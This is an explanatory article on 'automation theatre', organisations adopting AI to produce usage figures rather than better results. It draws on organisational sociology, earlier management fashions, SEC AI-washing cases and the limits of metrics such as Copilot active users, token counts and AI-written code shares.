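# Automation theatre: adopting AI to show usage rather than to improve results

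## What is automation theatre?

Automation theatre is the adoption or use of AI mainly to have usage that someone can count or show, rather than for its effect on the work. For example, two teams in a company might have the same AI assistant. People in the first team have rebuilt parts of their jobs around it and produce better work sooner. People in the second open it, ask it something, and then do the job the way they always did. The company's dashboard counts activity, so it shows the same figure for both teams, with nearly everyone using the assistant every week.

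Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, simulated a pair much like this. Each team had 167 people with access to an AI system for 149 days, and at least 98% of each team used it repeatedly. In one team, about a quarter of the people reached what Young treats as integrated work, which requires at least six weeks of activity, mostly in long multi-step sessions, with most tasks succeeding. In the other team, nobody did. A count of active users would have put the second team very slightly ahead. Young invented both populations and designed the failing team alongside the thresholds that detect it, so the simulation is not evidence of how common such teams are. It does illustrate that the same usage figure can result from very different ways of working.

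Automation theatre has no settled academic definition, and several other terms overlap with it. GP Strategies' *AI Theater* borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a performance before an audience. State of AI's *The Performative Adoption Diagnostic* uses "performative adoption" for programmes that tick boxes without changing work. "Tokenmaxxing" is narrower and means using as many tokens as possible (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and by which their use is billed) to look productive or rise in a ranking. Bergmann's *What is tokenmaxxing?* (2026) applies the word to employers rewarding heavy use, while The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times column, treats it as a status game among programmers. Automation theatre can involve far less use than tokenmaxxing, since one pointless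 query a month may be enough to keep a person "active".

### From access to outcome

Several steps lie between buying an AI tool and benefiting from it. People get access to the tool, they use it, the use changes how they do part of their job, the changed work produces more or better output, and the output helps achieve the outcome the organisation wanted, such as sales, solved problems, fewer faults or lower costs.

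*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that illustrates this. The company, which sells medical devices in China, gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff access to an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Use begins when a salesperson types in a query. The work has changed if that salesperson now prepares for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of the 40 to 60 it took to search by hand. The output would be more visits or better pitches, and the outcome would be sales. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. The salesperson may spend the saved half hour on email, or the hospital may decline to buy.

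Automation theatre stops at the second link, use. The licences and queries are real, but nothing further along the chain depends on them. Use is also the easiest link to count, because the software already logs it. Young notes that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts users as active if they have taken at least one intentional action in the past 28 days. Microsoft also publishes finer tiers, such as "habitual" for users active in nine of the past twelve weeks, but these also measure only activity.

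Shallow use of AI is not theatre if its purpose is to improve the work. Young cites monitoring data from the workforce-analytics company ActivTrak in which 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% reached the point of using it consistently as part of their work. Gallup found in May 2026 that 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, although two in three employees said it had improved their productivity. A person who uses AI to save ten minutes a week on routine letters is using it to improve the work, even though the benefit is modest.

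### Employees, managers and firms

Employees can inflate their own AI use. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies waste tokens on purpose to hit usage metrics. Others pretend to use AI, which leaves no trace in the logs. In a Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 full-time US workers, reported by HR Dive, one in six said they sometimes did this. Pretending to know about AI is a separate behaviour, and it may be declining. Fortune (2026) gives figures from WalkMe, a company that sells software-adoption tools, in which 45.2% of workers admitted in 2025 to having feigned knowledge of AI at a meeting, compared with 28.3% a year later. These surveys depend on what people will admit, so they are better evidence that the behaviour exists than of how common it is.

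Managers face a different audience, the executives above them. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) draws on interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months and describes them pretending that AI rollouts were succeeding because they feared for their jobs. Some wrote an error-free draft themselves and credited it to an AI tool that had failed to produce a single coherent version. The interviews show why an executive could sincerely believe in a success that the people doing the work had never seen, though a sample of 50 can't establish how widespread this is.

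Firms put on automation theatre for investors and customers. It is hard to judge from outside because the same usage count means different things for different companies. Google said in 2025 that its models processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, according to the column in The Star. That figure is close to a sales volume for a company that sells AI, but tokens are an expense for the companies that buy it. A retailer or bank that offers its own AI usage as proof of progress leaves investors to work out whether that usage improved results.

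Employees can inflate a firm's AI adoption figure without anyone lying. They make queries they don't need, their managers include those queries in reports, and the firm uses the reports to produce an accurate count of usage.

### AI washing, fauxtomation and failed pilots

That accuracy is what separates automation theatre from AI washing, which is claiming AI that is not there. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, described AI washing as "making false artificial intelligence claims, similar to greenwashing", as Fitzmaurice, in *Companies face hefty penalties for product hype*, reports. Researchers often use a looser version and look for a gap between how much a company talks about AI and how much it invests. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) finds that Chinese listed companies with a wide gap earned unusually high stock returns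 in the three to six months after disclosure, so the talk can pay for a while. (The phrase has a second, unrelated sense: Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, uses it for companies that blame AI for layoffs that had other causes.)

"Fauxtomation" means hiding human work so that machines look smarter than they are, a definition quoted in Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*. The writer Astra Taylor coined the word in a 2018 essay for Logic's *Failure* issue, but the practice is much older. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* goes back to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton of the 1770s with a human player hidden inside.

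A single product can involve both. The restaurant-technology company Presto Automation told investors that its AI eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, but the vast majority of orders through that version of the product needed human help, according to the SEC (2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. In a criminal case, US prosecutors alleged that the shopping app Nate, which claimed to complete purchases with AI, had an actual automation rate of "effectively zero percent" and relied on hundreds of overseas contractors (Fortune, 2025). In automation theatre, the AI does run, but running it makes no difference to the work. The categories can overlap. Enriquez's managers practised a small, private form of fauxtomation when they passed off their own drafts as the tool's to keep the theatre going.

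People most often confuse theatre with honest pilots that fail, because from the outside both look like money spent on AI with nothing to show for it. Young cites a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA in which 95% of generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, but treats the figure as directional only because the report was preliminary. Even an exact figure would not measure how common theatre is, since a pilot exists to find out whether something works and may find that it doesn't. Built In's *Tokenmaxxing Explained* quotes the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who favours tracking employees' token spend, as saying of workplace AI use that "some of it will be experiments that'll fail, that's fine". The way to tell the two apart is to check whether anyone decided beforehand what result would count as failure. If the project gets that result and continues because the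 usage chart looks healthy, it has become theatre.

### Would the use continue if nobody counted it?

This question is a workable way to tell apart the two teams from the opening. If the company switched off the dashboard, the first team would keep using the assistant, and would complain loudly if someone took it away. The second team would stop using it within weeks.

Companies rarely run the experiment. The closest example is the medical-device firm, which lowered its monthly requirement for every non-production employee from 200 queries to 100, with branches adopting the change at different times. Gong and colleagues estimate that the change cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, of which about 26 were repeats or unrelated to work. Non-repeated, work-related queries fell by under three, too small a drop to distinguish from no change. The test was only partial, because the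 firm kept counting queries and still required the first 100.

The test is much harder to apply while people are still learning a tool. In the month before the requirement, when use was voluntary, only 14.8% of the firm's employees had tried the assistant. By the end of June, three months into the requirement, 59.1% had. If the company had stopped counting in the first week of April, most of the newcomers would presumably have stopped using the assistant, and the test would have classed their use as theatre. But some of them may have been a few weeks away from discovering the ten-minute hospital briefing. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2026) that most people won't try something new without an incentive to change. Reluctance is common among programmers, and DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* reports that about 30% of developers trust AI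 output "a little" or "not at all". When early use is forced, the test only starts to distinguish learning from theatre once people have had a fair chance to find out what the tool is good for.

Counting AI use can also reduce it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace in which workers competed for contract extensions. They relied on AI less when an evaluator could see them doing so, and did worse work as a result. They feared looking unsure of their own judgement. Workers with this fear would use AI more if they were not observed.

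Passing the test doesn't prove that the tool is useful, since people keep many habits that nobody counts and that don't improve their work. The test concerns why people use the tool, so judging whether it improves results requires separate evidence about outcomes.

### Terms for reading the evidence

A token is about three quarters of a word, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), so a 7,500-word exchange is about 10,000 tokens. Token spend is the number or cost of the tokens a person or team uses in a given period. It once tracked human effort at least loosely, because somebody had to type, but with coding agents it no longer does. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps on a person's instruction, sometimes for hours without supervision, and it can start further agents for parts of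 the job. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, told a columnist in The Star that one agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens a week. The columnist, who coded with an agent for four or five hours a day, had used a few million in total.

Programmers' work leaves records such as commits and pull requests. A commit is a saved change to code. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a team's shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. Counts of commits and pull requests measure output. One programmer may save in ten commits what another saves in one, and a merged pull request can introduce a new bug.

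To learn whether a tool caused an improvement, researchers would ideally run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Otherwise, the people who take up AI may be those who were keen or already fast. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can work out how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Companies seldom hand out tools or rules by lottery, so much of the evidence comes from a substitute, difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that got some treatment with the change, over the same months, in a group that had not yet got it:

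effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the untreated group)

At the medical-device firm, nineteen branches moved to the lower query target in July 2025, others followed later, and fifteen kept the old target through December. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that monthly queries per person fell from 110 to 75 in branches that switched and from 110 to 105 in branches that did not. Queries fell by 35 in the first group, but they also fell by 5 in the second, perhaps because of holidays, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 30. This estimate is reliable only if queries in both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody changed the target. Gong and colleagues found that the two groups had been following similar trends before the switch, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

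The last distinction is between self-reported time, which is a worker's own estimate of the hours AI saved, and measured time, which comes from a clock or a log. Newport discusses a survey of 6,000 digital workers who estimated that AI saved them an average of 11 hours a week, though only 13% reported any improvement in their company's performance. Two possible explanations are that workers leave out the time they spend waiting for AI agents to finish, and that they forget the time they spend switching between several tools to get one usable answer. Measured time would include both if the clock ran from before the first prompt until the work was fit to use.

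## Why would an organisation adopt technology for show?

An organisation can gain from a technology that does nothing for its work if investors, customers or regulators think better of it for having the technology. Sociologists developed this argument long before generative AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and companies had elaborate formal structures (departments, programmes, rules, job titles) when researchers kept finding that daily work bore little relation to them. The usual explanation was that formal structure coordinates work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that it also earns legitimacy, meaning general acceptance that the organisation is run properly, which brings in money and protects the organisation from criticism.

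### Legitimacy and decoupling

Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these structures "myths". A myth in their sense is a belief, whether true or false, that some procedure is the rational way to reach a goal, held so firmly that nobody asks for evidence in the particular case. Their examples include technologies. Using an accepted technique makes an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern", whether or not the technique is efficient, and protects managers from accusations of negligence. They mention econometric analyses, which can reassure investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, the managers can point to the analysis as proof that they decided prudently. An executive who buys an AI assistant for the whole company is similarly protected from later accusations of having ignored AI.

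A structure adopted to win outside approval may be useless in daily work, or get in its way. Refusing to adopt it would lose the organisation support, admitting that it doesn't fit the work would defeat the purpose of having it, and promising reform would concede that the present arrangements are deficient. According to Meyer and Rowan, the stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure, lets people work as they see fit, and avoids checking closely how the two are related. Goals become vague, data on results disappear, and the organisation is judged by the kind of work it does rather than by what the work achieves. In their example, a hospital treats patients and tries to ignore its cure rate. A company does the same when it reports how many people use its AI tools but never checks what the tools achieved.

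Usage dashboards are compatible with the theory's prediction that organisations will avoid inspection because, although they cover everyone, they check only conformity. They can confirm that staff have taken up the tool without measuring how much it helped, which could be embarrassing. Meyer and Rowan expected evaluation to survive in roughly this form, as a ceremony.

Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. People assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and those closest to the work quietly fix whatever the official procedure gets wrong. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent". The middle managers in Enriquez's interviews also fixed the work, but they lied to their superiors by crediting an AI tool with drafts they had written themselves.

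The theory also predicts that automation theatre should be most common where output is hard to appraise. Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a continuum, with producers whose output customers can easily inspect at one end and schools, research units and government offices at the other. A bottling plant that installs a useless machine will see its cost per bottle rise, but a policy team that adopts a useless AI assistant may never find out it is useless, because nobody had a good measure of the team's work beforehand. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and thought that commitment to accepted practices might make some of them more effective in the long run.

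### Imitation and fashion

Legitimacy explains why an organisation would want a structure that others approve of, but not how so many organisations end up with the same one. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies with power over the organisation, such as a government or a dominant customer. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next. In the mimetic process, managers who can't tell what will work copy organisations that seem to be succeeding.

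Imitation is probably the most relevant of these to AI, since few executives can know in advance what a new model will do for their company, but all of them can read what a competitor has announced. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, point out that when people understand a technology poorly, copying others may be an easy way to find something useful. So copying an AI policy is weak evidence of theatre. The risk is that a company may copy a competitor's announcement and rules but miss the months of adjustment that made the tool useful there, which are much harder for an outsider to see.

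Practices that spread this way also go out of favour, somewhat as clothes do. Abrahamson (1996), an article on management fashion, argues that while only social and psychological forces shape demand for fashions in clothing, managers also adopt fashionable techniques because technical or economic change has left their organisations performing worse than they should, and they hope to learn something that will help. *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (Kennedy and Fiss, 2009) likewise treats economic and social considerations as interacting in adoption decisions. On this view, the same executive can want AI both for show and for results, so asking which of the two led a company to adopt it may be the wrong question.

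### What did earlier fashions bring?

Total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors throughout an organisation, was one of the most popular management techniques of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Staw and Epstein studied what 100 of the largest US industrial corporations gained from quality programmes, work teams and "empowerment" (giving employees more say). They counted press articles that mentioned a company alongside one of these techniques, and adjusted the counts for the company's size or total press coverage. They also used another research team's interviews with managers to identify 36 companies that had made serious efforts to implement TQM. This let them distinguish being known for a technique from using it.

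Staw and Epstein found that neither implementing total quality management (TQM) nor press coverage linking a company to popular management techniques predicted any change in profitability over three to five years. Both predicted a better reputation in Fortune magazine's annual survey, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate large companies. Among companies with the same size, profitability and 1991 rating, those that had implemented TQM scored about 0.35 points higher by 1995 than those that had not, on a measure whose standard deviation across companies was 0.88. Press coverage predicted a further gain. Raters judged these companies more innovative and better managed but no sounder financially, and they were right about the finances.

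Chief executives whose companies the press associated with popular techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, whereas company profitability had no significant effect on their pay in most of the tests. Long-term pay, which boards usually tie to performance targets, showed no such benefit. Staw and Epstein's data show that adopting a fashion was rewarded, but not that executives adopted it for the reward. They wrote that settling the question would take surveys of executives' motives or direct observation of their decisions. They also allowed that TQM might have reduced defects or made workers more satisfied without visibly affecting profits.

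An organisation's reasons for adopting a practice seem to depend a great deal on when it adopts. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, examined total quality management in more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy, measured partly by a national accreditation body's ratings. AcaWiki's summary of the study lists among its hypotheses that closer conformity to the standard version would go with greater legitimacy and lower efficiency, and reports strong support for the framework as a whole.

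Those results concern the consequences of adoption and don't establish motives, since a hospital might have copied the standard programme because it sincerely believed the programme was the best one. *The Sequence of Isomorphism*, by Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann, gives more direct evidence about motives. It used surveys on quality management in higher education and health care, and found that early adopters were more likely to have practical reasons for introducing it, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to what their field expected of them. People may not remember or admit why they adopted something, but a bias towards respectable answers would discourage late adopters from giving this reason, because following others is not flattering.

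Information technology is a closer parallel to AI than quality management is. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) summarises Wang's study "Chasing the Hottest IT", published the same year. He followed 109 large US companies between 1994 and 2003, and eight technologies that had each been fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses and enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that runs a company's orders, stock and accounts on one system. For each company, he recorded how often the press mentioned it alongside a technology that was rising in popularity, and how much it had budgeted for that technology.

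A 1% increase in these joint mentions was associated with a 0.52% higher Fortune reputation score in the following year, and with about 0.27% more salary and bonus for the chief executive. The reputational gain appeared even when the company had not invested in the technology. Each $1 million of actual investment was associated with about $45,000 more pay for the chief executive the next year, however the company performed. Wang also associates each $1 million with a gain of 0.66 points in reputation, on a scale from 1 to 10. That estimate can't hold for large differences in spending, because at that rate about $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

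Companies that engaged with a technology after its press coverage had peaked gained no reputation from it. This is some of the best evidence that observers were rewarding fashion, because a technology such as a data warehouse doesn't become less useful when the press covers it less.

Investors showed similar enthusiasm during the internet boom, when a company could associate itself with the new technology just by changing its name. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) examined companies that adopted a dotcom name. By Rau's account, their shares earned cumulative abnormal returns (gains beyond what the market's movements would predict) of around 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement. The effect was similar whatever the company's involvement with the internet, so investors seem to have been paying largely for the name rather than for any change of strategy it might have signalled.

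Together, these studies make it likely that executives could have gained from adopting technology for show. But they are all observational, so some unmeasured factor, such as an energetic chief executive, might have produced both the fashionable projects and the good reputation. Staw and Epstein reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by comparing each company's reputation with its earlier reputation.

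### The pressure to adopt AI

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that became a model for AI usage mandates. He told staff that "reflexive" use of AI was now a baseline expectation of everyone at the company. Performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, and teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Shopify also has a dashboard that tracks usage. Lütke's stated reason was that using AI well is a skill people learn by using it a lot. He wrote the memo for employees and said he was posting it because someone was leaking it, which is some evidence that he did not write it to impress investors.

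Three weeks later Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced similar rules on performance reviews and new hires. The theory of imitation under uncertainty would predict this, but it could also happen if two executives had tried the same tools and independently reached the same conclusion.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired some engineers who missed a deadline to start using AI tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described the episode in August 2025 on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Coinbase had bought licences for two AI coding tools, and colleagues told Armstrong that it would take months for even half of the engineers to adopt them. He told every engineer to start using the tools by the end of the week and called a Saturday meeting for those who had not. Some had good reasons, such as having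 just returned from a trip, and Armstrong fired the rest. The rule only required engineers to set the tools up, with regular use to come after training, so they were fired for not trying AI, before anyone had had time to get results from it.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture had begun collecting data on how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week, and had told managers that promotion to leadership roles would require "regular adoption" of AI. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial reason to look like a heavy user, as well as a practical reason to want consultants who know the tools. But weekly log-ins are weak evidence that employees know the tools or benefit from them, since a manager who wants a promotion can log in with very little effort.

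Surveys suggest that some of the pressure comes from executives' fear of falling behind or losing their jobs, and from investors who expect quick returns. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. In a poll of about 500 chief executives commissioned by the software company Dataiku the same year, 74% thought they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI. They also judged that around a third of AI initiatives were more for appearance than for business value. IBM and Dataiku both sell AI products and benefit from this urgency, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. In a late 2025 survey by the advisory firm Teneo, just over half of investors expected AI projects to pay off within six months, while 84% of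 the chief executives of large companies thought it would take longer.

If investors want evidence within six months and the results will take two years, executives have a reason to show something in the meantime. Usage is one of the few things a company can truthfully report as growing during that period.

### Which motives are on record?

The rules and the reasons executives give for them are well documented. Lütke wrote about learning, Armstrong described his impatience with slow adoption, and chief executives in IBM's survey admitted to a fear of falling behind. Lower down, developers in Gergely's reporting and managers in Enriquez's interviews described inflating AI use or faking its success to meet a target or keep a job.

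When outsiders say a particular company adopted AI to impress investors or customers, they are nearly always inferring it from the rewards on offer, or from the fact that the company measures log-ins and not results. Stated reasons can't settle the matter, because a company that wanted to impress investors would publicly give the same reasons as one that wanted its staff to learn. What a company measures is better evidence, though still imperfect, since managers may count log-ins just because the software reports them automatically. Unusually, executives in the Dataiku poll said themselves that some AI projects were for appearance, but the poll asked about AI initiatives in general and did not identify which projects they meant.

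### When display becomes deception

A company under the same pressure can also claim to use AI that it does not have. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements over such claims, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $400,000 in total. Delphia had told the public that it made better investment decisions by using machine learning to analyse its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity. According to the SEC, it had never built an algorithm that did this. Delphia admitted this to the agency's examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim. It paid $225,000 of the total and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

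If Delphia had fed client data into a model and ignored the output, that would have been automation theatre. Its claim to analyse the data would have been true, but its claim that the analysis improved its decisions would still have been false. A company that reports only its usage avoids making the second claim. This may be part of the appeal of usage figures, although no enforcement case could establish that.

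### Adoption as a bet on learning

Companies have a good defence for adopting AI without a measured return, because nobody can measure the return on a tool before people have learned to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's trial costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a use worth $10 million. The trial is worth $2 million on average, twice its cost, even though four out of five companies that run it will get no return.

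Wang's longer-run results support this defence. Companies that invested more than their peers in fashionable information technology performed worse the following year, but better by the third year. Companies that the press merely mentioned alongside the technology did neither better nor worse. Most of the eight technologies eventually became part of how the adopting companies worked, whereas many companies that took up TQM or similar programmes dropped them once they went out of fashion. Economists have found similar delays before older technologies improved performance. In the hospital study, early adopters had a further advantage because they were the ones who adapted the new methods to their own work.

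The parallel with AI has limits. Wang's sample consisted of large, mostly admired companies, and those that could afford to keep investing for three years may have been better run to begin with. Some of the technologies were also hard to use for show. Once a company runs its orders through an ERP system, employees do their job by entering orders there and have no older method to fall back on, so paying for ERP commits the company to changing its work. An AI assistant usually sits beside the existing way of working, so a company can pay for licences and employees can open the assistant every day without changing anything.

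The defence also fits some mandates better than others. Armstrong's one-week deadline was harsh, but it asked engineers for little more than a first try, which is how learning starts. A rule that counts senior managers' log-ins towards promotion keeps rewarding them for opening the tool long after they know whether it is useful to them. In the invented example, the trial is worth its $1 million only if the company can recognise the $10 million use when somebody finds it. To do that, the company needs to know what people did with the tool and whether their work improved, which it cannot learn from a log-in count.

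## What do usage counts record, and why do they fail as targets?

Log-ins are about the crudest measure of usage. The software also records how many people used a tool, how many queries they made, how much of its output they kept and how many tokens it processed. The definition of each figure determines what a person has to do to raise it.

### Active users and queries

A Copilot user can stay "active" with one very small action every 28 days. According to Microsoft, submitting a prompt in Word counts, but opening the Copilot pane doesn't. In Copilot's chat window, clicking a ready-made prompt also counts.

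Companies usually quote active users as a percentage, and Microsoft divides by the number of employees who have a licence. Suppose a company of 1,000 people gives licences to the 200 who seem keenest, and 160 of them are active. Its adoption rate is 80%, although only 16% of its staff use the tool. It could reach 100% by taking licences away from the 40 inactive users, which might be a sensible way to save money but wouldn't increase anyone's use of AI.

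Microsoft has also made the percentage easy to compare. *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard* (zachminers, 2025), a post on the company's blog, announced two kinds of benchmark. The internal kind compares a group with the rate that its mix of roles would predict. If 60% of a company's salespeople and 80% of its engineers are active, a team made up half of each should be about 70% active. The external kind compares the whole company with the top 10% and top 25% of similar companies, so most companies will always fall short. A manager whose team is well below its benchmark has a good reason to ask whether people need training, but could also close the gap by reminding everyone to click once a month.

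Query counts rise with every prompt, whether or not the response is useful. Microsoft's figure for actions per user counts only the initial request, not whether the person then copied the summary or used the draft. Someone who asks for an email three times and gives up has taken three times as many actions as someone who gets a good one on the first attempt, so improving the tool could lower the count.

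Copilot's dashboard also converts actions into "assisted hours" and dollars, which look much more like outcomes. The method Microsoft described in 2025 counted each search, summary or draft as six minutes of assistance and valued each hour at $72 by default, so a hundred prompts became ten hours, or $720. The six-minute figure came from two studies, one of 163 people looking up information in files, emails and calendars, and one of 147 people drafting a blog post. A pointless query counted for the same six minutes. Summarising a one-hour meeting after it ended counted as a full hour, even for someone who had sat through it.

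Microsoft describes assisted hours as a general estimate and warns that Copilot is unlikely to be the only cause of changes on the dashboard. In late 2025, Microsoft (2025) expanded the definition to include meetings for which someone had opened an automatic recap, and told customers that this would raise their totals, including those for earlier months.

### Accepted suggestions, AI-written code and tokens

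Early AI coding assistants worked like predictive text, offering the next few lines for a programmer to accept or ignore. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. It indicates value better than a query count does, because a person has looked at the output and chosen to keep it. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) found that this rate was a better predictor of how productive programmers felt than measures of how much suggested code survived. But programmers can feel productive without being productive, and the rate still counts a suggestion that someone accepts and deletes a minute later. It is also a poor measure for coding agents, which make changes directly instead of offering a stream of suggestions.

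The share of code written by AI depends on how code is counted. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in its filing to go public that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also didn't specify how much of this code went into use without human changes.

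These choices can change the figure a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into production code in May. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The gap was wider in late 2025, when Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was even slightly useful, including scripts that someone ran only once.

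Even the exact share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much more a company produces. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 90 of them, the output is the same and the programmer has more time for other things. If the programmer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before, the share is again 90%. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that low-effort, low-value code of this kind would keep the productivity gain below twofold even at a 90% share.

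Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since then, and the company now reports much larger gains. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The October filing put "contributions" in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. That is possible, but "contributions" may include more than merged code.

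A job Claude did in April 2026 is better evidence that it helped. It made over 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. That reduction is an outcome, and it would be worth just as much if the fixes had been half as long.

Token counts include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. An agent typically rereads the whole history of a task at every step, so its token use grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, an agent that finishes in 10 steps reads 55,000 tokens, and one that takes 20 steps reads 210,000. An agent that gets lost can easily use several times as many tokens as one that goes straight to the answer. If usage is measured in dollars, it also rises when a person switches to a more expensive model, even if the number of tokens stays the same.

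The logs are still useful. In *AI Use Is Not AI Value*, the consultant Rasmus (2026) argues that token counts should be used to control costs, where they can reveal runaway agents and poor choices of model.

### How many of Google's engineers had adopted agents?

In April 2026 Google and Steve Yegge, a well-known programmer who used to work there, disagreed in public about how far its engineers had adopted AI. Yegge wrote that Google's adoption looked the same as John Deere's, the tractor maker, citing a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. By this account, about 20% of engineers were power users of agents, 20% refused to use AI, and 60% were still using Cursor, an AI code editor, or a similar chat tool. Willison (2026) quotes both this post and a reply on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used coding agents every week. A week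 later, Yegge wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously to support his account.

Yegge didn't accept weekly use as the test. *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back* reports that he thought better measures were token use and whether engineers had replaced their older habits with agents. He offered to retract his criticism if Google could show that its engineers were working at that level.

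Both sides' figures can be right. Google's reply gave no total number of engineers, so suppose there were 50,000, of whom 40,000 ran an agent at least once a week and 10,000 used more than four million tokens a day. Adoption would be 80% by the weekly measure and 20% by the token measure. An engineer who mostly chatted with an AI tool but ran an agent every Friday would be in both Google's 40,000 and Yegge's 60%.

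Yegge's test is more demanding and would probably exclude most people who use agents only for show. But it would also include anyone who left an agent repeating the same steps without progress. Neither test measures whether Google's engineers were building better software.

### A weak link to value

A count may have little to do with value even when nobody is trying to raise it. The software industry learned this from lines of code, which managers liked because they were easy to count and roughly indicated a project's size. Barry Boehm's COCOMO model (1981) used the expected number of lines to estimate how much work a project would take, which was reasonable as long as the project resembled those the model was based on.

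Lines of code worked less well for judging productivity. In 1978 Capers Jones, then at IBM, showed that they make better programming languages look less productive. Suppose a program takes 10,000 lines in an old language, with ten months of coding and five months of design and documentation. In a newer language it takes 2,000 lines and two months of coding, while the other work still takes five months. The project finishes in seven months instead of fifteen, but measured productivity falls from about 670 lines a month to about 290.

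Line counts also penalise better programmers. In the 1996 documentary *Triumph of the Nerds*, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft complained about IBM's habit of counting code in thousands of lines when the two companies worked together. He asked why Microsoft should make less money if a developer could do in 4,000 lines what would otherwise take 20,000. Andy Hertzfeld, an early Apple engineer, recalls that in 1982 managers asked engineers to report each week how many lines they had written. His colleague Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of a graphics program, making it about six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2,000, and a few weeks later the managers stopped asking him for the form.

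The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra suggested in 1988 that we think of lines of code as "lines spent" rather than lines produced, since someone has to maintain them. "Spent" describes tokens even better, because the company pays for them. Rasmus says token targets repeat the mistake of measuring work by lines of code. Token counts are also easier to inflate, because nobody has to type the tokens.

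### Gaming

Once people are judged by a count, some of them will raise it in ways that don't serve its purpose. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. He observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to the relationships between economic figures that central banks were relying on to control the money supply.

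Goodhart's point was about statistical relationships, so it applies even when the original data were good. A company might find that its most productive engineers use the most tokens. This could easily be true while use is voluntary, because the heaviest users are those who have found something useful to do with the tool. If the company then sets a token target, engineers who haven't found a use for the tool will start running agents on anything at hand, and high token use will no longer identify the productive ones.

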